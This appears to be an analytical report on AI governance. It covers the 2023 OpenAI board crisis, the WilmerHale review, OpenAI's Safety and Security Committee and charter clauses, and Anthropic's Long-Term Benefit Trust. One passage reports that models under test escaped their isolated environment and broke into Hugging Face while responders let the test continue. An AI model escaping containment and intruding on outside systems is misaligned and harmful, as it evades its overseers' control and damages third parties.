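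Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She had been unhappy with Altman's management for over a year, and in a September 2022 document, apparently shared with Altman, she complained of "constant panic" and shifting priorities. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Toner said Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Two of the company's most senior executives were therefore telling directors much the same thing, which must have looked like strong confirmation.

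The evidence was weaker than it looked, because much of what Sutskever knew had come from Murati. The memo included a story about why Altman had left an earlier job, which Murati had heard from a colleague, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. He did not speak to the other possible witnesses named in the memo either, and said of this, "it didn't occur to me". He relied on Murati for the claim about GPT-4 Turbo and never asked Kwon. He admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB. He now thinks that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

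His admissions don't show that the claims were false. Murati had first-hand knowledge of the GPT-4 Turbo exchange and repeated her account under oath, and the outside directors had spoken to her. The directors also had their own experience of the ChatGPT release and the startup fund. But the two executives shared one set of screenshots, so their accounts were closer to one source than to two. A board could make the same mistake if it treated several employees' warnings about a dangerous model as independent when they all relied on a single test.

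Field reports that Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document on 16 November that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day. Toner acknowledged in testimony, reported by Field and Lopatto, that they had not asked Altman or Brockman for their side, pulled their personnel files or consulted Microsoft beforehand. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

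The announcement attributed the decision to "a deliberative review process", which had found that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board's work. The announcement gave no examples and did not mention the DSB.

### Why the decision did not hold

The announcement gave employees very little basis for judging the decision. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chairman, resigned within hours. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Whether or not those reports were accurate, the directors had given employees no detailed explanation of their own.

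Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman and now held his job. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and wanted Altman to remain chief executive. Toner complained that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own conversations with directors had been a significant factor in the removal. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati said that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust and that OpenAI was in danger of falling apart.

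Both accounts may be true, and together they help explain the board's silence. Most of the damaging detail came from two serving executives. Publishing it would have exposed them, and Murati had not agreed to defend the decision in public. On Sunday 19 November the board issued a second statement, saying that Altman's conduct had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Like the first, it gave no examples. Murati told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that she was not putting her name to a statement, apparently this one.

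That night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Murati, who had already sided with Altman, exchanged 78 text messages with him over 14 hours from Sunday evening. At about 2:30 a.m. she told him that things were going "very bad", because the directors were convinced that he could not be chief executive. Shear was the company's third chief executive in three days, and staff later cited the decision to replace Murati as evidence against the board.

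Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares to outside investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, according to press reports, and a collapse would have ended the sale. According to Heath, Lightcap, the chief operating officer, estimated in a text that weekend that it would cost $25 billion to pay employees for their equity if they left, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares.

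It is impossible to tell how far the employees acted out of self-interest, loyalty to Altman or anger at an unexplained decision. Sutskever's behaviour is a reason not to assume that money was the only motive. He voted for the dismissal despite holding roughly $4 billion in shares. He testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend, and that he withdrew his support because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed".

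Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave credible. Nadella testified that he had offered to create an AI project at Microsoft for Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. He feared they would otherwise start a new company, and he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology". Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and built its own products on OpenAI's models, so employees could expect to continue similar work there. Without the offer, hundreds of people would have had to find new jobs separately, and few employers had enough computing power for their research. In his lawsuit, Musk accused Microsoft of helping to engineer the reversal, which Nadella disputed.

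More than 750 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join the new Microsoft venture. Murati's signature came first. The employees wrote that "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" had jeopardised the company's work and mission. On the morning of Monday 20 November, Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning and that Sutskever had signed.

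With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the four votes after Sutskever changed sides, so they had the legal power to continue, but they would have been governing a company with almost no staff.

Directors of a nonprofit might accept even the destruction of its company if they thought the company had become a danger to the mission. Sutskever testified that executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. As he remembered it, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think these were such circumstances. Her position also had the difficulty that if the staff had moved to Microsoft, the research would have continued there, outside the nonprofit's control.

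On the Saturday, directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, might have run the combined company. Toner called this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, and the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

The board agreed to rehire Altman on 21 November. He had told the directors that he would return only if they were replaced by a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me". But D'Angelo, one of the old directors, stayed on the board, and Altman at first returned without a seat on it. According to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned at the trial whether the nonprofit's board could really appoint and dismiss executives, citing texts from that weekend between Altman, Nadella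 and Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became the new chairman.

Altman has conceded part of Molo's point. In a 2024 podcast that the jury heard, he acknowledged that the board had the legal ability to dismiss him but said "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure". Questioning him afterwards, Savitt showed that the old board had formally dismissed Altman, rehired him and appointed its own successors. That is legally correct, but Altman still helped set the terms on which the directors who had dismissed him left.

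### The WilmerHale review

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to review what had happened. OpenAI has made public only a summary of the review, published in March 2024. According to that summary, the firm read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives.

WilmerHale found that Altman was dismissed because trust between him and the directors had broken down, and not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, making a full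 inquiry or letting Altman respond. It also found that they had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

Sworn testimony has since supported the criticism of the process. Toner confirmed that the board had not given Altman a hearing, and Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Sutskever's testimony contradicts a passage in Hagey's account in which he expected them to cheer, but it agrees with WilmerHale's finding that the directors did not anticipate the revolt.

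WilmerHale's finding about discretion means that the directors were allowed to dismiss Altman but not obliged to, which would be true of most dismissals of a chief executive. It leaves open whether the decision was a good one. The summary also contains no finding on whether Altman made the disputed statements about the DSB or whether they were false. WilmerHale did conclude that the announcement of 17 November accurately recounted the directors' decision and reasons. This establishes that the directors believed Altman had not been candid, but not whether the firm agreed with them.

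The new board used the review to express full confidence in Altman, who then rejoined the board. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the aftermath was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. McCauley had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, since Altman had earlier proposed him as a director. But when lawyers asked Sutskever about Taylor and Larry Summers, another new director, he said he had no reason to doubt their independence. WilmerHale's work may have been thorough, but outsiders can't check its conclusions against its evidence.

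### Was it a decision about safety?

WilmerHale's finding is the best evidence that the board did not remove Altman over a claim of catastrophic risk. The firm had access to far more material than any journalist, and it interviewed the people who had made the decision. Murati, the source of the GPT-4 Turbo allegation, described her criticisms of Altman as "completely management related". The board's actions also suggest that catastrophic risk was not the reason. Directors who thought that a model was about to cause a catastrophe would surely have done something about the model, but the board's announcement placed no restriction on any model, and the board put Murati in charge of the company when she already led the research, product and safety functions.

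McCauley took the other view at the trial, that a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot believe its chief executive. She had thought OpenAI's structure promising when she joined in 2018, but it depended on the leadership keeping directors informed, and by 2023, she said, "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She expected the stakes for AI safety to become much higher. Three of the six matters on her list were about safety reviews, and a fourth was about the board's lack of a safety expert.

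David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, supported this view as an expert witness. He testified that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was needed, a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour, and he was answering hypothetical questions, so his testimony does not help establish what Altman did. His reasoning does not depend on the disputed facts, though. Directors can hardly keep relying in good faith on an officer's reports after catching that officer in a false statement.

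One text message suggests that the directors were also thinking about the longer term. During the night of 19 November, Murati told Altman that board members did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or surpasses human abilities, and OpenAI exists to make it benefit humanity. Murati was summarizing the directors' views in the middle of a crisis, and she no longer sided with the board. But she wrote the message only days after the vote, well before anyone had a lawsuit to prepare for.

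WilmerHale's finding and McCauley's testimony can both be true. The directors may have had no concern about the safety of any particular product and still have believed that they would not hear about a dangerous one in time. In that case, a breakdown in trust caused the removal, and the breakdown mattered partly because of safety. This explanation fits the evidence better than the claim that the directors tried to stop a dangerous model, which has very little support, or the claim that the dispute had nothing to do with safety.

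One reasonable objection to McCauley's view is that it could turn almost any quarrel with a chief executive into a safety matter. Directors who wanted better information could also have taken milder steps, such as requiring the DSB to send its decisions straight to them or hiring someone to audit releases. Toner's testimony describes one softer attempt, in which Altman agreed to talk to D'Angelo about how he dealt with OpenAI's staff. She later learned that Altman had either not had the conversation or had not used it to address the problem. One failed attempt is weak evidence that no procedure would have worked, but it helps explain why the directors doubted that Altman would cooperate with one.

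### What one case can establish

The OpenAI case shows that a board with undisputed legal authority over a chief executive can still fail to make a dismissal stick. It is much less useful for explaining why this dismissal failed. The staff letter, the share sale, Microsoft's offer and the board's silence all worked against the board within four days, and there is no comparable dismissal in which one of them was absent. If the board had published two or three documented examples on the Friday, it might have kept the support of Murati and many of the staff, or the share sale and the jobs at Microsoft might have decided the matter anyway. The jury that ruled against Musk did not have to decide why the dismissal failed or whether the directors had been right about Altman.

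The case also cannot show how directors weigh a disputed claim of catastrophic risk, because nobody had brought the board evidence that a particular model might cause mass deaths and asked it to hold the model back. If the board had delayed a model for three months and given its reasons, employees might have reacted quite differently than they did to the unexplained loss of their chief executive, and Microsoft would have had no departing team to hire.

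## OpenAI's board since 2023

OpenAI has since adopted written rules for cases where its directors want to hold back a particular model, a situation they did not face in 2023. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release, and the company's directors may not consider profit when deciding safety matters. Most of these rules date from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised and the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for allowing it.

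### New directors and a safety committee

Of the directors in November 2023, only Altman and D'Angelo are on the board now. Most later members had run or advised large organisations. They include Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. The old board had deadlocked over adding an AI safety specialist, but the new board appointed Zico Kolter in August 2024. OpenAI described him as a Carnegie Mellon professor who works mainly on the safety and robustness of AI models.

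The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was much weaker at first than it is now. OpenAI (2024) announced it on 28 May 2024 and named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. The committee could make recommendations to the full board, but Altman was also the chief executive whose releases it reviewed. In September 2024 Kolter became chair and Altman left the committee. The board set out the committee's new authority in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI had not published two years later.

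### The 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate the nonprofit from the business. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it and fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions", but by then the company had dropped the proposal and agreed that the nonprofit would keep control.

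Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had a strong bargaining position because they supervise charities. Jennings represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both officials agreed not to object to the new structure in return for about 20 commitments, but neither formally approved it. California's commitments are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract that OpenAI signed, and Delaware's are in a statement issued a day later.

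The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through its Class N stock, which carries the sole right to appoint directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that vote on directors. The Foundation's board can give up this control by giving up the Class N stock.

Other investors have one power over directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by lawyers and a former employee who had campaigned against the original plan, reports that stockholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The Foundation held 26% of the shares at the time. If it voted against a removal, the other holders would need about 90% of the remaining shares to remove the director, and the Foundation would then choose the replacement. Investors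 could therefore remove a director who kept delaying models, but only if they were almost unanimous.

### What directors may consider

Paragraph 8 of the California agreement describes a clause in the company's charter about "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". On these issues, directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The clause also covers everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role. On all other matters, directors have the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation.

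A release decision shows the difference most clearly. Suppose a model is expected to earn $3 billion next quarter and an outside evaluator wants a three-month delay. Most customers would use a rival's similar model in the meantime, so the public would lose only $300 million in benefits. A catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion.

Directors of an ordinary PBC who gave every dollar equal weight would count both losses, $3.3 billion in all. They would delay the model if that lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than

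$3.3 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 3.3 in 10,000.

OpenAI's directors have to leave out the $3 billion, so their threshold is

$0.3 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.3 in 10,000.

A director who thought the delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 should vote to release the model at the ordinary PBC but delay it at OpenAI. A director who thought the reduction was 1 in a million should vote to release it at either company. The clause lowers the evidence needed for a delay, but it does not affect the argument about how likely a catastrophe is.

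The rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues, and not stockholders' financial interests, has the most effect when a delay would hurt the company far more than the public, as when customers can easily switch to a rival. If no other model could do the same work, a delay might hurt users more than OpenAI's stockholders, and directors could properly count the users' loss as part of the mission.

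Directors can also reintroduce commercial arguments as arguments about the mission. They might say that revenue pays for safety research, or that a delay would hand the lead to a less careful developer. A director could cite the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the company must use in carrying out its mission, for or against a delay. The Charter lists technical leadership among its principles, which supports the argument against delay, but it also contains a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first.

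The clause adds little when the board wants to halt a model, since courts would probably protect that decision at any public benefit corporation (PBC). It matters more when the board wants to release one. If minutes showed that directors had rejected a warning because of the quarter's revenue, that would be unremarkable at an ordinary PBC, but at OpenAI it would be evidence that they had broken the company's charter.

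No court appears to have interpreted the clause, and neither attorney general's published terms define a safety or security issue. A decision to release a model despite a warning about biological weapons surely counts as one. It is less clear whether the clause covers the safety team's budget or a launch date that leaves little time for testing. Not For Private Gain faults the clause for not expressly covering lobbying, where the company's interests and the public's may also conflict.

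### The committee's power to halt a release

The SSC belongs to the Foundation, and the company cannot abolish it. Under the California agreement, it oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. In a dispute over risk, the committee could therefore stop a release because its members doubted the tests in the safety policy, even if management correctly reported that the model had passed them all.

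The company and the Foundation also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must give the contract to California's attorney general, but it has not published it and is not required to. Outsiders therefore don't know which actions need approval, or whether the company must ask before it acts.

The published wording does not mention stopping a training run, and "up to and including" could mean that halting a release is the strongest measure available to the committee. The unpublished contract may go further. This uncertainty matters because OpenAI's most serious known incident, in mid-2026, involved models that it was still training and testing, and the company paused some of that work afterwards.

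The committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation and cannot be a director of the company. Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees but cannot vote. He receives the information the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are given about safety and security. In 2023, by contrast, Toner had to ask for proof before she learned what a safety review had decided. But if managers keep a test result from the company's directors, Kolter has no automatic right to it either.

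The company must also give the Foundation reasonable access, free of charge, to its research, models and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. In principle, the committee could borrow several of the company's engineers and have them repeat a disputed test.

### What the attorneys general can find out

Senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission" for these meetings. The Foundation must also give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to

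- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduce its other Class N rights
- moving either headquarters out of California.

The attorney general can demand the information needed to review such a change and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The Foundation must also give advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority. Delaware has a broader right to advance notice of significant changes to corporate governance. If OpenAI breaks the California agreement, the attorney general can take it to court in San Francisco. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent.

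These rights mostly protect OpenAI's governance structure. None of them expressly requires OpenAI to report a dangerous test result, a vote by the SSC or a release that an evaluator opposed. Bonta's office could ask about such things at a quarterly meeting, but it would need to know what to ask. The attorneys general are therefore well placed to stop OpenAI from weakening the committee's powers, but they are much less likely to notice if the committee fails to use them.

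### The outcome of *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk brought claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, but the jury found unanimously that he had sued too late. The case therefore produced no ruling on what OpenAI's leaders owe to its charitable purpose. According to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the jurors took less than two hours and did not get past the first question on the verdict form.

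The jury's role was advisory (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune, 2026).

The case established that Musk had missed a three-year deadline. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, so the duties of the nonprofit's directors remain unsettled. Even a verdict for Musk would have given little guidance to a director facing a warning about a model, because his complaint was about OpenAI's turn to profit. The sworn testimony, including Kolter's account of what his committee has done, is of more lasting value than the verdict.

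### What a public offering would change

OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees in August 2026 that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connects those plans with the July board appointments of David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY.

The California agreement does not make the Foundation's control depend on the company staying private. OpenAI could sell ordinary shares to the public without changing the Class N stock, and the sale alone would not require 21 days' notice. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will remain in force after a listing.

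Each time OpenAI sells new shares, the Foundation's percentage falls, and other stockholders need a smaller portion of the remaining shares to remove a director against its wishes. Not For Private Gain calculates that a fundraising round in March 2026 may already have cut the Foundation's stake from 26% to 22.3%. If so, they would now need about 86% of the remaining shares, which is still a very high bar.

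A stock market listing would also let more stockholders sue. While OpenAI is private, a suit over the PBC balancing duty requires 2% of the shares, worth about $17 billion at the March valuation. After a listing, $2 million worth would be enough. Investors who disliked a delay made for safety would still have a weak case, because the balancing duty does not apply to safety decisions at OpenAI. They could more easily challenge a borderline decision by arguing that what the board called a safety issue was really a commercial one.

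A stock market listing might also make the committee's powers easier to assess. Companies that sell shares to the American public generally have to file their charters and material contracts, which could include the contract with the SSC.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

Critics mainly object that the people who run the Foundation also run the company it is supposed to control. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors make up the company's entire board. The Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors is therefore a weak check, because most of the Foundation's directors would have to dismiss themselves. Weissman, one of the critics, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

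OpenAI says the arrangement is meant "to avoid fragmented governance". This reason has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards hear about the business first-hand and would find it hard to claim later that nobody had told the Foundation. A wholly separate board would know less and might repeat the mistakes of 2023. But an SSC member who sits on both boards may have to halt a release that they supported as a director of the company. The California agreement addresses this conflict by requiring annual training on the two sets of duties, which the company's own compliance officer provides with outside lawyers. OpenAI had not answered a request for details of any other safeguards for the Foundation's independence when Route Fifty published *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

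Several directors have business reasons to want the company to do well. Not For Private Gain counts six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including Taylor, whose company Sierra builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and both bankers, whose firms are customers. A majority of the company's board must be independent, but the board decides who qualifies. The Foundation also has a large financial interest. Its stake was worth roughly $190 billion in 2026, so a 10% fall in the company's value would cost it about $19 billion, many times the $1 billion it planned to spend on grants over the following year. It will also receive extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which Not For Private Gain says could bias the committee towards speed.

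The committee also depends on management for facts. Its members are part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone worked for the committee full-time. When asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor said that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". The committee could check management's claims by using the Foundation's right of access to the company's people and models, but there is no sign yet that it has done so.

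In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI said that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would oversee the investigation, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about any of the earlier signs. If it had not, it could not have used its power to intervene during the weeks when doing so might have prevented the attack.

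The best evidence that the committee acts is Kolter's testimony in May 2026. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions the committee's requests for more data had held up a release. He also said that management had not resisted. The governing documents would read the same if the committee had never met, so his testimony adds evidence they could not, and it weakens the claim that the nonprofit's control is illusory. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or over what risk. Management may have accepted the delays because it respects the committee, or because they were short and cost little. Nobody has reported a case in which the committee insisted on an expensive delay that management opposed.

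In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government, so he is unlikely to be complacent. He is also the second Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. Delaware had required the Foundation to have two such directors within a year. California's version of that condition refers to a "current" director, so it may have meant that one of the existing directors should leave the company's board, but none has done so.

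Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and describes the figures as subjective beliefs. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable. A director with those estimates would accept very long delays for even a small reduction in risk, so he and management are quite likely to disagree. He also wants outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least annually, but the attorneys general did not require it to disclose what the committee had asked for or whether management had agreed.

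## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release through its safety committee. Anthropic relies on a small group of outsiders, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), who elect most of the company's directors. Trustees who think the board is taking too much risk with a model can replace some of the directors, but with one narrow exception, they cannot stop the release themselves.

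### A stockholder with no money at stake

The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that Anthropic wrote into the 2021 documents for its Series A, an early funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company and its lawyers used the time to redesign it. Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, calling it an experiment and saying the company was not yet ready to recommend the design to others.

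Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. It serves the public benefit named in the company's charter, whereas an ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's trustees must use their powers to make sure that the company strikes the balance expected of a public benefit corporation (PBC).

The trust's power comes from a single share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the share has no economic rights and no vote on general stockholder matters, but the trust can generally use it to elect and remove the Class T directors. Under the original plan, the five-member board would have one Class T director, then two, then three. The timing depended on dates and on how much money the company had raised, and Anthropic committed to letting the trust elect a majority within four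 years. Anthropic chose to phase in the trust's power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in the design and thought that young companies often work best with few people to consult.

The board later grew to seven seats. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, though it has seldom had four directors in office. In October 2026 loops worked out who had elected each director, and counted Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan as the trust's choices. (Anthropic's announcement about Liddell did not mention who had appointed him, so loops identified his seat by elimination.) The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps, a software executive, resigned in May. Narasimhan had joined only in April, so by this count the trust's directors outnumbered the others for a few weeks at most.

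### Trustees and directors

The trust has places for five trustees. Four people held them when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July 2026
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined in October 2026.

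Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fifth seat has been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become an Anthropic executive.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors. Zinner explains that they do so by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Terms last a year, and trustees can renew them without limit. When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, it said that existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", which suggests that the company influences the selection but has no vote.

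In late October the board had six members and one vacancy, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs the board. Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital, hold the other two seats outside the trust's control. The trust's three directors made their careers in other industries. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and later of General Motors, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis.

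Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the share filing. Sharma describes the committee's role as helping to oversee the safety and security of models, which is much vaguer than the authority to halt releases that OpenAI gave its committee. The trust put both members on the board, so trustees who thought the committee was too relaxed could try to replace them.

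### The share structure adopted for the public offering

Anthropic rearranged its stock for the offering in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of common stock and offered only Class A to the public.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
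| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not elect, and the founders can decide that vote by themselves. They vote their single Class F share as a group. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), if a majority of the founders still involved cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow the proportions in which Class A stockholders voted. Selling more Class A stock does not reduce the founders' 50.1% of the vote.

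In November 2026, seven founders and four trustees could together choose every director. Amazon and Google, the largest outside investors, hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the company but have no part in choosing directors, because their Class N shares carry no vote. If they sell those shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to voting Class A shares.

Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share no longer exists, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so that investors cannot replace the whole board at one meeting. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run the company until then, and the trust to run it afterward.

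### What trustees can do about a model

Popular AI reports that under Anthropic's share filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or setting strategy. Their influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice. However, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions.

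That description fits a decision about a model in one situation. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, as Sharma explains, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. But if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' AI already poses, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Trustees could then block the plan directly by refusing, without having to replace anyone.

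This power does not cover the most likely kind of dispute, in which managers conclude that a model is safe in itself and an outside evaluator disagrees. Managers do not need the trustees' approval in that case because they are not relying on the argument about other companies. They also write the risk report, so they have considerable control over which argument it rests on. The approval requirement is part of a company policy, which is usually easier to change than a charter.

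Under the charter in force before the offering, the trust also had a right to advance notice of certain major steps. According to loops, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Notice would give trustees time to object or to speak to the directors they had elected. Neither example covers an ordinary release to customers.

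### A dispute over one director

Suppose the trust has filled its empty board seat, and the seven directors vote four to three to release a new model. The three directors the trust did not choose and one Class T director vote for the release, and the other three Class T directors vote against it. The trustees think the model is unsafe and want to replace the Class T director who supported the release.

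The trustees must first agree among themselves to remove a director. If they decide by majority, as they do when appointing a trustee, three of the four current trustees must favour the removal, and a two-two split would leave the director in place.

The next step depends on which seat the director holds. For three of the four Class T seats, the trustees can remove the director and elect someone who shares their concern without further approval. The board might then vote four to three to withdraw the model. The founders cannot use their 50.1% of the general vote to prevent the replacement, because that vote does not cover these seats.

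The remaining Class T seat belongs to a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for this seat, or the director's removal without cause, meaning without an allegation of misconduct. In either case, the committee can pass the decision to the company's employees. Voting for a release after studying the evidence is a business judgment, not misconduct, so removing the director for that vote would be without cause and the committee could contest it.

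Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on the committee, which can challenge the trust. Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed its shares, normally expects directors independent of management to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that somebody else controls. Anthropic qualifies for this exemption because the trust elects most of its board, as the Reuters report explains. The trust's power over the board therefore allows Amodei to serve on the committee.

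The director leaves if the employees side with the trustees and stays if they side with the director. After a removal, the committee could also reject the trustees' replacement, and the employees would vote again. If they rejected the replacement, the board would have six members divided three to three, and a tied vote does not reverse an earlier board decision. Before the offering, the chief executive could break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

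Employees' votes would be hard to predict. The founders hold no Class E stock, and many people joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. But employees often own shares, and a delay could reduce their value. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against directors who had not explained their decision to remove him. The trustees would probably need to publish their reasons, which might mean disclosing confidential test results.

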